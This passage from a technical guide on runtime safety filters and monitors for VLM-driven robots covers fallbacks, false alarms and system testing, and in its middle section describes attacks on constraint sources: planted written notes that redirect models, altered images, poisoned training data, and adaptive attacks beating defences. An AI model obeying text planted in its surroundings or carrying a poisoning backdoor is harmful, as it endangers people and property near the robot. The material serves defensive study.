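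The fast detector converts a description of the scene into a feature vector and compares it with stored vectors from earlier safe operation. If even the closest matches are too different, it raises an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the stored observations would not trigger an alarm. With a small embedding model, one check, including object detection, took about 0.05 seconds on a drone's onboard computer.

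The language model then chooses between continuing and one of several fallbacks. In a real flight test, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone occupied the landing site, the model chose an alternative.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at telling dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, but it was slower. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning selected a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the hardware timing test, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to answer, compared with 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers used on the real drone.

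Smaller models have since reduced response times. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the response time of a 7-billion-parameter VLM from about 25 seconds to 0.5 seconds by compressing its weights and speeding up its calculations. A model compressed with a different method, NF4, performed competitively on still images but recognised only 10.6% of anomalies in video. A team that compresses a monitor should therefore repeat the whole accuracy test, on video as well as on single images.

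### How far the robot travels before it reacts

Suppose a mobile robot is moving at 1 m/s, the VLM takes 2 seconds to assess an image, and the robot can brake at 2 m/s². The robot travels 2 m while it waits and another 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while it brakes, or 2.25 m in total. If it captures an image once a second, a hazard that appears just after one image won't be captured until the next, by which time the robot may have travelled another metre. Even with no delay between images, the robot would have to stay below 0.47 m/s to stop within a clear distance of 1 m.

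With a fast detector, the robot can slow down before the VLM responds. Suppose the detector takes 0.05 seconds, and the robot then brakes to 0.2 m/s and holds that speed until the VLM responds 2 seconds after the alarm. The robot travels 0.05 m before the alarm, 0.24 m while slowing down, 0.32 m at low speed and 0.01 m in the final stop. The total is 0.62 m, about a quarter of the original distance. A false alarm delays the robot by less than two seconds.

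The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that time spent on diagnosis can cause the collision the diagnosis is meant to prevent. Late advice can also be out of date. In the navigation system described in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), the VLM answers one to two seconds late, so the planner gives its advice exponentially less weight as it ages. This discounting is sensible for a choice between two routes, but a hazard warning, like a semantic constraint, should last until there is evidence to lift it.

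### Keeping a fallback within reach

The robot needs to slow down enough that it doesn't pass its only way out while waiting for the verdict. Suppose the verdict takes 2 seconds, and the robot can stop in the corridor or turn into a side room 1.5 m ahead, but can't reverse. At 1 m/s, it would be half a metre past the door when the verdict arrives. At 0.7 m/s, it would still be short of the door and could do either.

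At each step, AESOP's planner calculates a nominal path and a path to each available recovery region, such as an alternative landing site. All these paths must share their first command, so the robot never takes a step that rules out all the recovery paths. The recovery paths must also coincide with each other for K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the robot follows this shared section while the language model runs. The paths then branch, and the robot can still take whichever one the model selects.

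Sinha and colleagues compared planners in 500 simulated drone flights, allowing the language model up to 1.5 seconds to answer. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen recovery region in 100% of flights. A planner that maintained fallbacks but did not account for the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

The researchers also prove that the drone reaches the chosen region within a fixed time, provided that a plan exists at the start and the model answers within K steps. This guarantee doesn't cover a hazard that the fast detector misses or a fallback that the language model chooses badly, and it fails if a network delay lasts longer than K steps. The planner should therefore have a default fallback for late answers, which must still be reachable after K steps.

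### Monitoring the policy's behaviour

A learned policy can also fail in an ordinary-looking scene. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that checks for erratic movement and lack of progress.

Sentinel detects erratic movement by checking whether a policy's successive predictions agree. Many policies predict a sequence of future actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping parts differ, adds up the differences during the run, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. To detect lack of progress, Sentinel prompts GPT-4o with the task, the time limit and a video of the run so far to determine whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average, which is acceptable when the robot has merely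 stalled.

In 20 real runs in which a robot pushed a chair, the consistency check detected 8 of the 10 failures and GPT-4o detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in the 10 successful runs. GPT-4o needed the video, because in a simulated box-closing task it called every successful run a failure when it saw only a single image.

Sentinel detects failures as they happen but isn't designed to predict them. It would also miss a policy that carries a full cup smoothly over a laptop and finishes on time. To catch hazards like this, the monitor has to examine the scene as well as the motion. Farooq and colleagues add that the monitor should look for situations that are becoming unsafe, because detecting them once they are unsafe leaves no time to react.

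Newer monitors are faster because they read the policy's internal state. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes one that estimates task progress from the policy's representations and needs only successful demonstrations for training. This monitor runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external foundation model.

### Choosing a fallback that suits the hazard

AESOP chooses from recovery regions that engineers have defined, and its planner does not check whether the path to a region crosses another semantic hazard. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with FORTRESS, a system that does most of its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong.

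During normal flight, a VLM looks for places that match a general strategy, such as "empty flat roofs", and the program stores their coordinates. A language model lists about ten ways the robot could be harmed in these surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The program then calibrates a threshold for how closely a description may resemble each danger. For example, a ladder passes, but a person on a ladder fails because the description is too similar to "worker injury".

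After an alarm, the planner searches for a path to a stored location that avoids both obstacles and places whose descriptions indicate danger. If it finds no path, it tries another location or strategy. On a real drone, finding landing sites took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, each safety check took 0.011 seconds and the path planner took 1.3 seconds.

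The accuracy of these checks depended on the embedding model. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best model correctly classified 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. Its average accuracy over the two classes was 90%, compared with 73% and 66% for two other models. Those two did better than it on artificial descriptions of boats and road vehicles, which is another reason to test at the robot's own site. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and its stored locations are fixed, even though a roof that was empty a minute ago may now have people on it.

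In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested a VLM's choice of fallback on a small harbour ferry prototype. Their program draws up to 15 numbered paths on the camera image, each over open water, and the VLM picks one or tells the boat to hold its position. The human operator can take over at any time. The 40 test scenes showed divers' flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs, and at least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable in each scene.

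| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
| Always steer to starboard | 50% | 13% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |

With only 40 scenes, the differences are uncertain. In the ten fire scenes, following GPT-5's choice put the boat an average of 3.5 m farther from the fire after a simulated minute, while keeping its course put it 4.3 m closer. GPT-5 took 16 seconds per answer. A version with minimal reasoning took under 7 seconds and chose acceptably in 60% of scenes.

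The models often described a hazard correctly but still picked a poor path. They also overlooked small cues, especially the divers' flag. If the VLM times out, returns an invalid answer or produces no majority, the boat holds its position by default. People considered holding position acceptable in only 45% of the scenes.

Later systems also have the VLM choose from a list and leave the motion to other software. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system in which the VLM identifies what is blocking the road and selects a recovery action. Separate software calculates and checks the trajectory, and an invalid answer triggers a fallback. *ForkCast* (2026) addresses robot policies that fail when something hides or moves an object. Changing the camera angle helps in some cases and correcting the arm movement helps in others, so the system compares both repairs with continuing unchanged.

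### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 check in 1,000 involves a real hazard, and a detector catches 95% of hazards but wrongly flags 2% of harmless scenes. In 100,000 checks, the detector catches 95 of the 100 hazards. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless scenes. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 22. At two checks a second, the robot would raise a false alarm about every 25 seconds.

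A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. If a threshold lowered the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%, 44% of alarms would be correct, but missed hazards would rise from 5 to 20. Repeated checks can work better. The table assumes that the hazard stays in view for three checks and that errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hazards caught | Alarms that are right |
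|---|---|---|
| One flag | 95% | 5% |
| Two flags in three checks | 99% | 46% |
| Three flags in a row | 86% | 99% |

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that requires three consecutive frames above its threshold. At two checks a second, this rule adds one second of delay, or 1 m of travel at 1 m/s. The rule also prevents fewer false alarms when errors persist. If half of the false flags come from persistent errors, such as a detector repeatedly mistaking a real stop sign for a picture on a billboard, about 1% of harmless scenes still produce three flags in a row, and only about 1 alarm in 13 is correct.

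Designers who combine detectors face a similar choice between stopping the robot on any alarm and stopping it only when the detectors agree. Sentinel stops the robot if either of its detectors raises an alarm, because each catches failures that the other misses. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) requires agreement between a detector of unfamiliar observations and a detector of uncertain actions. Requiring agreement caught 91% of failures. Accepting an alarm from either detector caught all of them but very often stopped successful runs.

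Like other errors, false alarms add up over a task. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, 98% of harmless runs with 200 independent checks will contain at least one. Agia and colleagues therefore calibrate their consistency check on whole runs, which limits the share of successful runs that it interrupts. This limit applies only to runs like those used for calibration. When the box in their simulation had unfamiliar dimensions, three detectors based on image similarity flagged every successful run. UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions as unsafe, so it can also intervene needlessly.

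The best argument for two stages is that how much a false alarm disrupts the robot's work depends on the response. The first alarm can be sensitive if it only makes the robot slow down. In the example with 2,093 alarms, a second model as accurate as GPT-4 was in the air taxi test would confirm about 85 of the 95 real hazards and 200 of the 1,998 false alarms. About 3 in 10 fallbacks would be justified, but the robot would miss 15 of the 100 hazards instead of 5. For hazards that could injure someone, the robot should keep its distance even if the second model classifies the alarm as false.

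### When stopping is dangerous

Self-driving cars usually respond to uncertainty by slowing down, pulling over or stopping, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of cases where this caused harm. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in a San Francisco neighbourhood, blocking its narrow streets. In 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. In another case, a car stopped suddenly with a pedestrian pinned under a tyre.

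A robot arm can have the same problem. If it is holding a pan of hot soup over someone's lap when the alarm comes, freezing leaves the pan there. Cutting the power may be worse, because the gripper could open or the arm could sag. *Physical AI* notes that the machinery standard IEC 60204-1 normally requires an emergency stop to end with the power off, but allows exceptions when keeping the power on prevents further hazards. The survey recommends a fallback ladder, a ranked list of responses from which the robot chooses the best one that doesn't depend on a failed component.

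| Fallback for an arm holding hot soup | Where it works | Where it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still with the power on | An unknown object blocks the path ahead | The pan is above a person |
| Cut the power | The gripper is empty and brakes hold the arm | The arm drops the pan |
| Retrace the path | The space behind the arm is still clear | Someone has stepped into that space |
| Put the pan down | A clear, heatproof surface is within reach | A child can reach the surface |

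Tsai and colleagues describe a robot whose usual stop is safe with an empty container but throws water towards a person when the container is full. A gentler stop can avoid this, but it has to start earlier. With braking limited to 0.86 m/s², as in the earlier example of a nearly full cup, stopping from 1 m/s takes 0.58 m instead of 0.25 m. The monitor's time limit therefore has to depend on what the robot is carrying.

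Choosing a fallback is especially difficult for humanoid robots because they can fall over when they stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a monitor, trained in simulation, that predicts whether an emergency stop would still succeed. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a damped fall for states in which the robot can no longer stop upright. Its stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of about 180,000 simulated starting states. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state as standing in balance and requires a person to reset the robot before it moves again.

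Designers can address much of the risk from unforeseen hazards before any alarm. If the robot has no safe fallback while it holds a hot pan above a person, the safety filter should prevent it from moving the pan there. The filter can enforce this rule without knowing what might go wrong.

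## Protecting the constraint source from manipulation

Someone can also deliberately cause a hazard to be left out of the constraints. The filter can't protect against this, because it enforces whatever constraints it receives. If a person gets the VLM to label the laptop harmless, the filter has no barrier function for the laptop, and the cup can pass over the keyboard while every remaining h stays positive. An attacker can manipulate the robot's measurements too. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) shows that false sensor data can make a barrier-function filter accept unsafe commands.

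### Where manipulation can enter

| Entry point | Constraint lost | Constraint moved | Constraint invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or objects in the scene | The model accepts a false notice and drops the laptop rule | A misleading label attaches the rule to the book beside the laptop | A false warning closes a clear path |
| Spoken or typed instructions | Someone without authority lifts the rule | The rule now refers to a different laptop | The robot has to avoid the whole table |
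| Altered images | The detector overlooks the laptop | The region appears next to the laptop | The detector reports an object that isn't there |
| Tampered training data | The model ignores laptops in certain circumstances | The model misplaces regions in those circumstances | The model treats a harmless object as dangerous |

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes between instructions tampered with before they reach the robot and text the robot reads in its surroundings. Placing text in a room requires no access to the robot's software.

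Most measurements of attacks concern models that plan a robot's actions, but a model that supplies constraints receives the same images and instructions. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), written notes in photographs of a sorting task redirected GPT-4o in 27% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), malicious instructions led an unprotected GPT-4o planner to cause harm in 47.7% of simulated household episodes.

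The success of altered images depends more on what the attacker knows about the model. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that such images misled a model in up to 94% of cases when the attacker had full access to it. The same images misled another open model in at most 14% of cases and GPT-4o in about 1%.

Tampering with training data is the hardest form of manipulation to notice. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), tampering with 1% of the data let the attacker redirect a robot policy in 86.4% of attempts, while the policy still completed 95.2% of ordinary tasks. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) warns that a single malicious contributor can tamper with a shared dataset.

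### Text that can add a constraint but not remove one

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against the notes. The table shows how often the notes still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| The prompt tells the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| A separate call checks the plan against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
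| A program masks all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the text and followed it over the user's command. Stating the sorting rule in the command didn't help, and Gemini was misled most often with the rule included. This is a reason not to rely on safety rules that exist only in a prompt.

Masking works by hiding text from the model, but a robot needs some of that text. CORE's rule "around the wet floor sign" comes from a real warning, and a label may be the only way to tell that a bottle's contents are corrosive. *CHAI* (2025) concludes that filtering text or authenticating instructions works only in highly constrained settings, and that elsewhere the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate.

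A safety filter can avoid part of this problem by letting text, such as a warning, add constraints but not remove them. The system could query the VLM twice, once with the text masked and once with the original image, and enforce every constraint that appears in either answer. A false notice could not then remove the laptop rule, because the VLM would still produce it from the masked image. This method doubles the number of queries and produces more false constraints. It also fails if the masking program misses the text, or if a misleading object contains no text.

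### Separating observations from instructions

Chang and colleagues divide the work among three models. One extracts the instructions visible in the scene, another decides whether to follow the user or prioritize a safety cue, and the third plans the action. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system followed 100% of helpful cues, up from 45%, and 0.7% of misleading ones, down from 5.5%. The judging step was essential, because Gemini followed 36% of the misleading cues when the researchers added only the model that extracts the text. The full system worked less well with a small DeepSeek model, which followed only 38% of the helpful cues.

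A stricter design keeps the planning model away from untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses software agents in which one model plans from trusted input and a second, isolated model reads everything else and can only answer questions. Text in the untrusted content therefore can't add an action. In the cup example, a trusted program would always query the second model about which nearby objects water could damage. The image's contents couldn't cancel that query, but they could still change the answer, and therefore the constraint.

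Separation can also make agents less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, a software-agent system of this type, solved 77% of benchmark tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that researchers still lack a precise definition of the separation, and that a strict version may stop agents from acting on useful new information.

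### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the plans a language model writes for a robot. RoboGuard keeps its safety rules separate from the user's instructions.

Before the robot is used, its designer writes safety rules in plain language and describes the robot's possible actions. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. During operation, a separate "root-of-trust" language model receives the rules and a current map of regions and objects, but never the user's instructions. It works through each rule step by step and writes temporal logic formulas, such as □ ¬goto(region_1) for a region the robot must not enter.

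As in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, a program checks the proposed plan with an automaton built from the formulas. A plan that passes goes ahead unchanged, and RoboGuard replaces one that fails. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The failures in their tests came from missing or unsuitable formulas, which the proof doesn't cover. In some scenes, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

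The researchers tested 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of simulated environments. Under the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard, the robot carried out 92.3% of unsafe plans without the guardrail and 2.3% with it. With RoboGuard, the rate rose to 2.5% when the attacker could see its decisions and 5.2% when the attacker could also see its map, formulas and reasoning. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. In one set of tests, removing RoboGuard's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

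In these experiments, the robot completed all ten types of safe task, such as finding a place to sit, with and without RoboGuard. Each check took one model query and about 4,300 tokens (pieces of text).

RoboGuard did worse in an independent benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The benchmark used 300 unsafe household instructions, with hazards including fire, electric shock and poisoning, whereas RoboGuard's own tests used a mobile inspection robot. With GPT-4o as the planner, malicious instructions got past RoboGuard in 82% of episodes. The harm rate still fell from 47.7% to 23.9%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to replanning. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboGuard wrongly blocked 3.3% of safe instructions. RoboGuard also made safe tasks take 2.8 times as long with GPT-4o and 15 times as long with DeepSeek.

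A stricter guardrail can block so many safe instructions that the robot becomes useless. RoboSafe, which checks every action just before the robot carries it out, reduced harm to 5.8% in the GPT-4o tests but blocked 91% of safe instructions. *RoboSafe* (2025) had reported an 89% success rate on harmless tasks, so a buyer should ask for independent results on both harm reduction and performance on harmless tasks. Two other guardrails let more attacks through when they received the robot's camera image along with the text, and for one of them the rate rose from 33% to 64%.

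RoboGuard's main weakness is the map it uses to generate safety constraints. The root-of-trust model doesn't receive malicious instructions, but it does receive the map's object labels, which come from the camera. If an altered image causes a person to be labeled as a coat stand, the model has no basis for writing a formula that protects that person. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures and that preventing this requires safeguards for perception.

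### A fixed core inside the filter

Some rules need no language model at all. A designer can put the minimum distance from people and the speed limit near them directly into the filter, using a safety-rated sensor that doesn't pass through the VLM. If C_core is the set of states that these rules allow and C_VLM is the set that the model's constraints allow, the filter keeps the robot in

C_core ∩ C_VLM

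An attacker who manipulates the model can at worst remove all its constraints. C_VLM then contains every state, but the robot must still stay in C_core.

Invented constraints are a less obvious threat to the core. A falsely forbidden region behind the arm could block its retreat from a person and leave the quadratic program without a solution. The core therefore needs strict priority, and only constraints from the model should have slack.

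A fixed core can't recognise a laptop or tell water from sand, so it protects people much better than property. Designers can extend it with cautious general rules, such as keeping every open container level unless an authorised person says otherwise.

### Who may relax a constraint

An action can be physically safe but unauthorised. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, give the example of a hospital robot that reads a notice and delivers medicine to the wrong station without hitting anything. Their system gives the robot a digitally signed mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. Every piece of information also carries a source label, such as operator, camera, audio or model. The robot can use text from its camera to learn that a corridor is closed, but not to change its destination.

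In 240 trials with two language models, the planners followed an unauthorised change 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. The researchers call these results preliminary and have not yet tested the system in a full robot simulation.

The same labels could control who may change a safety constraint. The table gives one possible arrangement for the arm with the cup.

| Source | May add a constraint | May lift a constraint |
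|---|---|---|
| Text in the scene | Yes, with low priority | Never |
| The VLM's reading of the image | Yes | Only its own, after a separate measurement |
| An identified user | Yes | The laptop rule, after confirmation |
| The designer, through a signed update | Yes | Any rule, including the core |

The program has to enforce this table in ordinary code, because a model that decides who has authority can be manipulated. The labels also have to be right. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste in text from an untrusted source, and that one existing system treats a missing label as trusted. A robot that takes voice commands has a similar problem when a television is on. The program should therefore treat information without a reliable label as untrusted. Signatures don't correct perception errors, so a robot that confuses two rooms can still carry out a properly signed mission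 in the wrong one.

### Cross-checking sensors and models

Independent measurements make it harder for an attacker to move a constraint. Suppose three sensors locate the laptop and an attacker controls at most one. If two agree and the third puts the laptop 30 cm away, the filter can ignore the third. If only two sensors are available and they disagree, either could be right, so the filter has to keep the cup away from both positions.

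*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a drone. The filter assumes that an attacker controls up to s sensors but doesn't assume which ones. For every combination of sensors that might remain uncompromised, it works out which states would be consistent with their recent readings. It then chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all those states. To allow for ordinary sensor noise, it expands each state into a small region.

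The proof requires that the drone's state can still be determined after removing any s sensors, that the noise is bounded, and that the quadratic program has a solution. In the experiments, the drone received a zero-velocity command whenever the program had no solution. An earlier paper, *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), covers attacks so severe that several states remain possible, and its method likewise keeps the system safe for all of them.

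For semantic judgements, the equivalent is to add a constraint if any model proposes it and remove it only if all of them agree. This should work better against altered images than against written notices. Altered images rarely misled a second model in Chang and colleagues' tests, but two of Samarakoon and colleagues' 20 notes often worked on all three models, and every camera in a room can see the same notice. Weighing the cup with the wrist sensor avoids this problem because text can't change the cup's weight.

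A second model trained on separate data might also reveal tampering that ordinary tests miss. *!Imperio, smolVLA* reports that existing defences do not adequately protect robot policies from this kind of attack.

### Why a calibrated margin doesn't stop an adversary

The 5% error rate of the 3.5 cm margin around the laptop holds only for scenes that arise in the same way as the calibration scenes, but an adversary can choose the scene. If glare from a particular lamp causes the largest errors, someone who switches on the lamp whenever the robot passes can produce an error larger than the margin every time. Calibrating at 1% wouldn't help, because the attacker needs only one kind of scene that causes a failure. Measured miss rates have the same weakness, and so does any guarantee for the whole system that adds these rates together.

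Some versions of conformal prediction account for an attacker. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that changes too small to see can drastically reduce the share of correct prediction sets, and that robust methods restore the guarantee for changes up to a fixed size. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends such guarantees to numerical predictions, which could include a position margin, by enlarging the predicted range. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qian and Xing show that calibrating on attacked examples can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths.

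These methods need a limit on how much the attacker can change. A limit that allows only small changes to each pixel doesn't cover a notice on the table, which completely changes part of the image, or a false instruction, which doesn't change the image.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. In tests cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. Someone who posts a notice where a robot passes every day gets many attempts.

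Checks outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on a chatbot to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks a software agent's actions against permission rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging but limited, because the tests used one small model and one attack template. RoboGuard's 5.2% also comes from tests against an attacker who knew the system, but those tests used a single family of attacks.

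The cup-carrying arm's fixed core, signed permissions and sensor cross-check don't depend on secrecy. An attacker who has read the code still can't lift the distance rule without the designer's key, or override two uncompromised sensors by falsifying a third. Warnings in a prompt and models that judge scene text offer much weaker assurance, and Samarakoon and colleagues leave open whether their defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

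Such an attacker can still invent constraints until the robot stops working. The operator should therefore be able to see where each constraint came from, and the robot's fallback has to be safe even when someone triggers it on purpose.

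## Testing the complete system before use

A detector, a VLM and a filter can each pass their own tests and still fail together, and only a test of the whole system would reveal this. Suppose the VLM correctly forbids holding a cup of water above the laptop, and the filter stops the cup at the edge of that region. The nominal policy was never trained on the arm stopping there, so it pushes sideways and knocks the cup against a vase.

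### What to measure

A robot that never moves breaks no rules, so a team needs measures of both safety and usefulness.

| Measure | What to count for the arm with the cup |
|---|---|
| Semantic violations | Runs in which water passes over a real laptop |
| Collisions | Runs in which any part of the arm or the cup hits something |
| Safe success | Runs that finish the task without a violation or collision |
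| Intervention | The share of commands the filter changes, and by how much |
| Delay | The time from the laptop's appearance to an active constraint |
| Harm from intervention | Spills and collisions that would not have happened without the filter |

People should decide what counts as a semantic violation, because the system's own constraints leave out any hazard it missed. The list of harms also has to be broad. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) points out that a robot that fails in a home can spill liquids and drop fragile objects as well as cause collisions.

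The team can look for harm caused by the filter's interventions by running each starting position with and without the filter. Suppose the cup spills in 40 of 200 unfiltered runs and 12 of the matching filtered runs. If 5 of those 12 spills didn't happen in the matching unfiltered runs, the filter prevented 33 spills and may have caused 5. Many learned policies choose their actions partly at random, so the team should repeat those five pairs to check whether the spills were due to chance.

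A filter can have a large effect even if it rarely intervenes. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) describes a filter that changed 2.3 to 2.5% of actions in a test with three carried objects, and task success rose for two of them. The size of each change also matters, since one abrupt stop can spill a cup.

### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. *VLSA* presents AEGIS, a filter for such models that requires no retraining, and SafeLIBERO, a benchmark for testing it.

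AEGIS gives a VLM, GLM-4.5V, the instruction and a camera image, and asks for the one object most likely to obstruct the arm. An open-vocabulary detector finds this object, and two depth cameras supply its 3D points. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid covers the gripper. The barrier function measures the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, and the filter shifts this plane during the motion to avoid restricting the arm more than necessary. The filter takes 0.356 ms per step, not counting the VLM.

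SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a widely used test set for VLAs. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with the obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 randomised episodes, for a total of 1,600. The baselines were two VLAs without a filter, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

| Policy | Permitted motion | Episodes without collision | Tasks completed |
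|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Position only | 15.1% | 22.8% |
| π0.5 | Position only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | Position only | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5 | Position and rotation | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | Position and rotation | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Task completion rose with the filter because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which could then hide the target. But completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the long tasks with rotation. The filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, and the policy may not recover.

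The last row reports safety and success separately, so the share of episodes that were both safe and successful could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. The comparison also didn't include any other safety filter.

SafeLIBERO tests only collisions. It has no rules about which objects may pass above others, how far a cup may tilt or how fast the arm may move near a person. The VLM has to judge which objects are in the way, not which ones water could damage. Every scenario also contains an obstacle, so the benchmark can't measure how often a filter detects an obstacle that isn't there. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) introduces a benchmark that adds semantic safety, but it is also a simulation and can't fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

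### Starting with perfect labels

*VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect. A team can check such an explanation by replacing the VLM's answers with correct ones. If violations persist, the VLM's errors can't be their only cause.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested AEGIS this way. Even with the correct obstacle, it avoided collisions in only 73.0% of episodes, so more than a quarter of episodes had a collision that better labels would not have prevented. The 73.0% isn't directly comparable with the published 68.9%, because they also changed the control rate and how they counted collisions.

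Zhen, Jo and colleagues (*WBAG*, 2026) found out why by changing the filter in stages. The simulator identified the objects the robot needed to touch for every version, and the obstacle to avoid for the AEGIS versions. An episode counted as safe if no object moved more than 1 cm, apart from those the robot needed to touch.

| Filter on π0.5 | Safe episodes | Safe and successful | Successful but unsafe |
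|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.25% | 19.00% | 39.56% |
| AEGIS | 70.87% | 51.06% | 11.25% |
| AEGIS with a newer detector, SAM 3 | 72.94% | 55.56% | 8.13% |
| The same, with all obstacles included | 82.75% | 46.25% | 4.31% |
| WBAG, which also protects the whole arm and the held object | 97.38% | 59.38% | 0.68% |

The better detector added only two percentage points of safety. Covering all obstacles added ten, but the robot completed fewer tasks safely. The largest gain came with WBAG, which also replaced the ellipsoids with closer-fitting shapes. Protecting only the whole arm or only the held object gave less than 80% safety. WBAG completed about as many tasks as the unfiltered policy, but completed almost all of them safely. In another 38% of episodes, the arm stayed safe but didn't finish the task.

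Comparisons between filters can be unfair when only one has perfect information. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a system that corrects a whole predicted trajectory at once. It avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes, compared with 77.9% for AEGIS. However, the system received obstacle positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS result matches its published figure, which includes perception errors. Some of the difference may therefore come from the better information.

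Once the filter works with perfect labels and positions, the team should restore the real depth measurements, then the detector, and finally the VLM. If every test uses the same starting positions, the team can see how many violations each component adds.

### Injecting misses, delays and misplaced objects

The complete system may make too few errors in ordinary runs for testers to see how it handles them. Testers can therefore cause errors deliberately, which is called fault injection.

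| Injected fault | What the cup-carrying arm should do |
|---|---|
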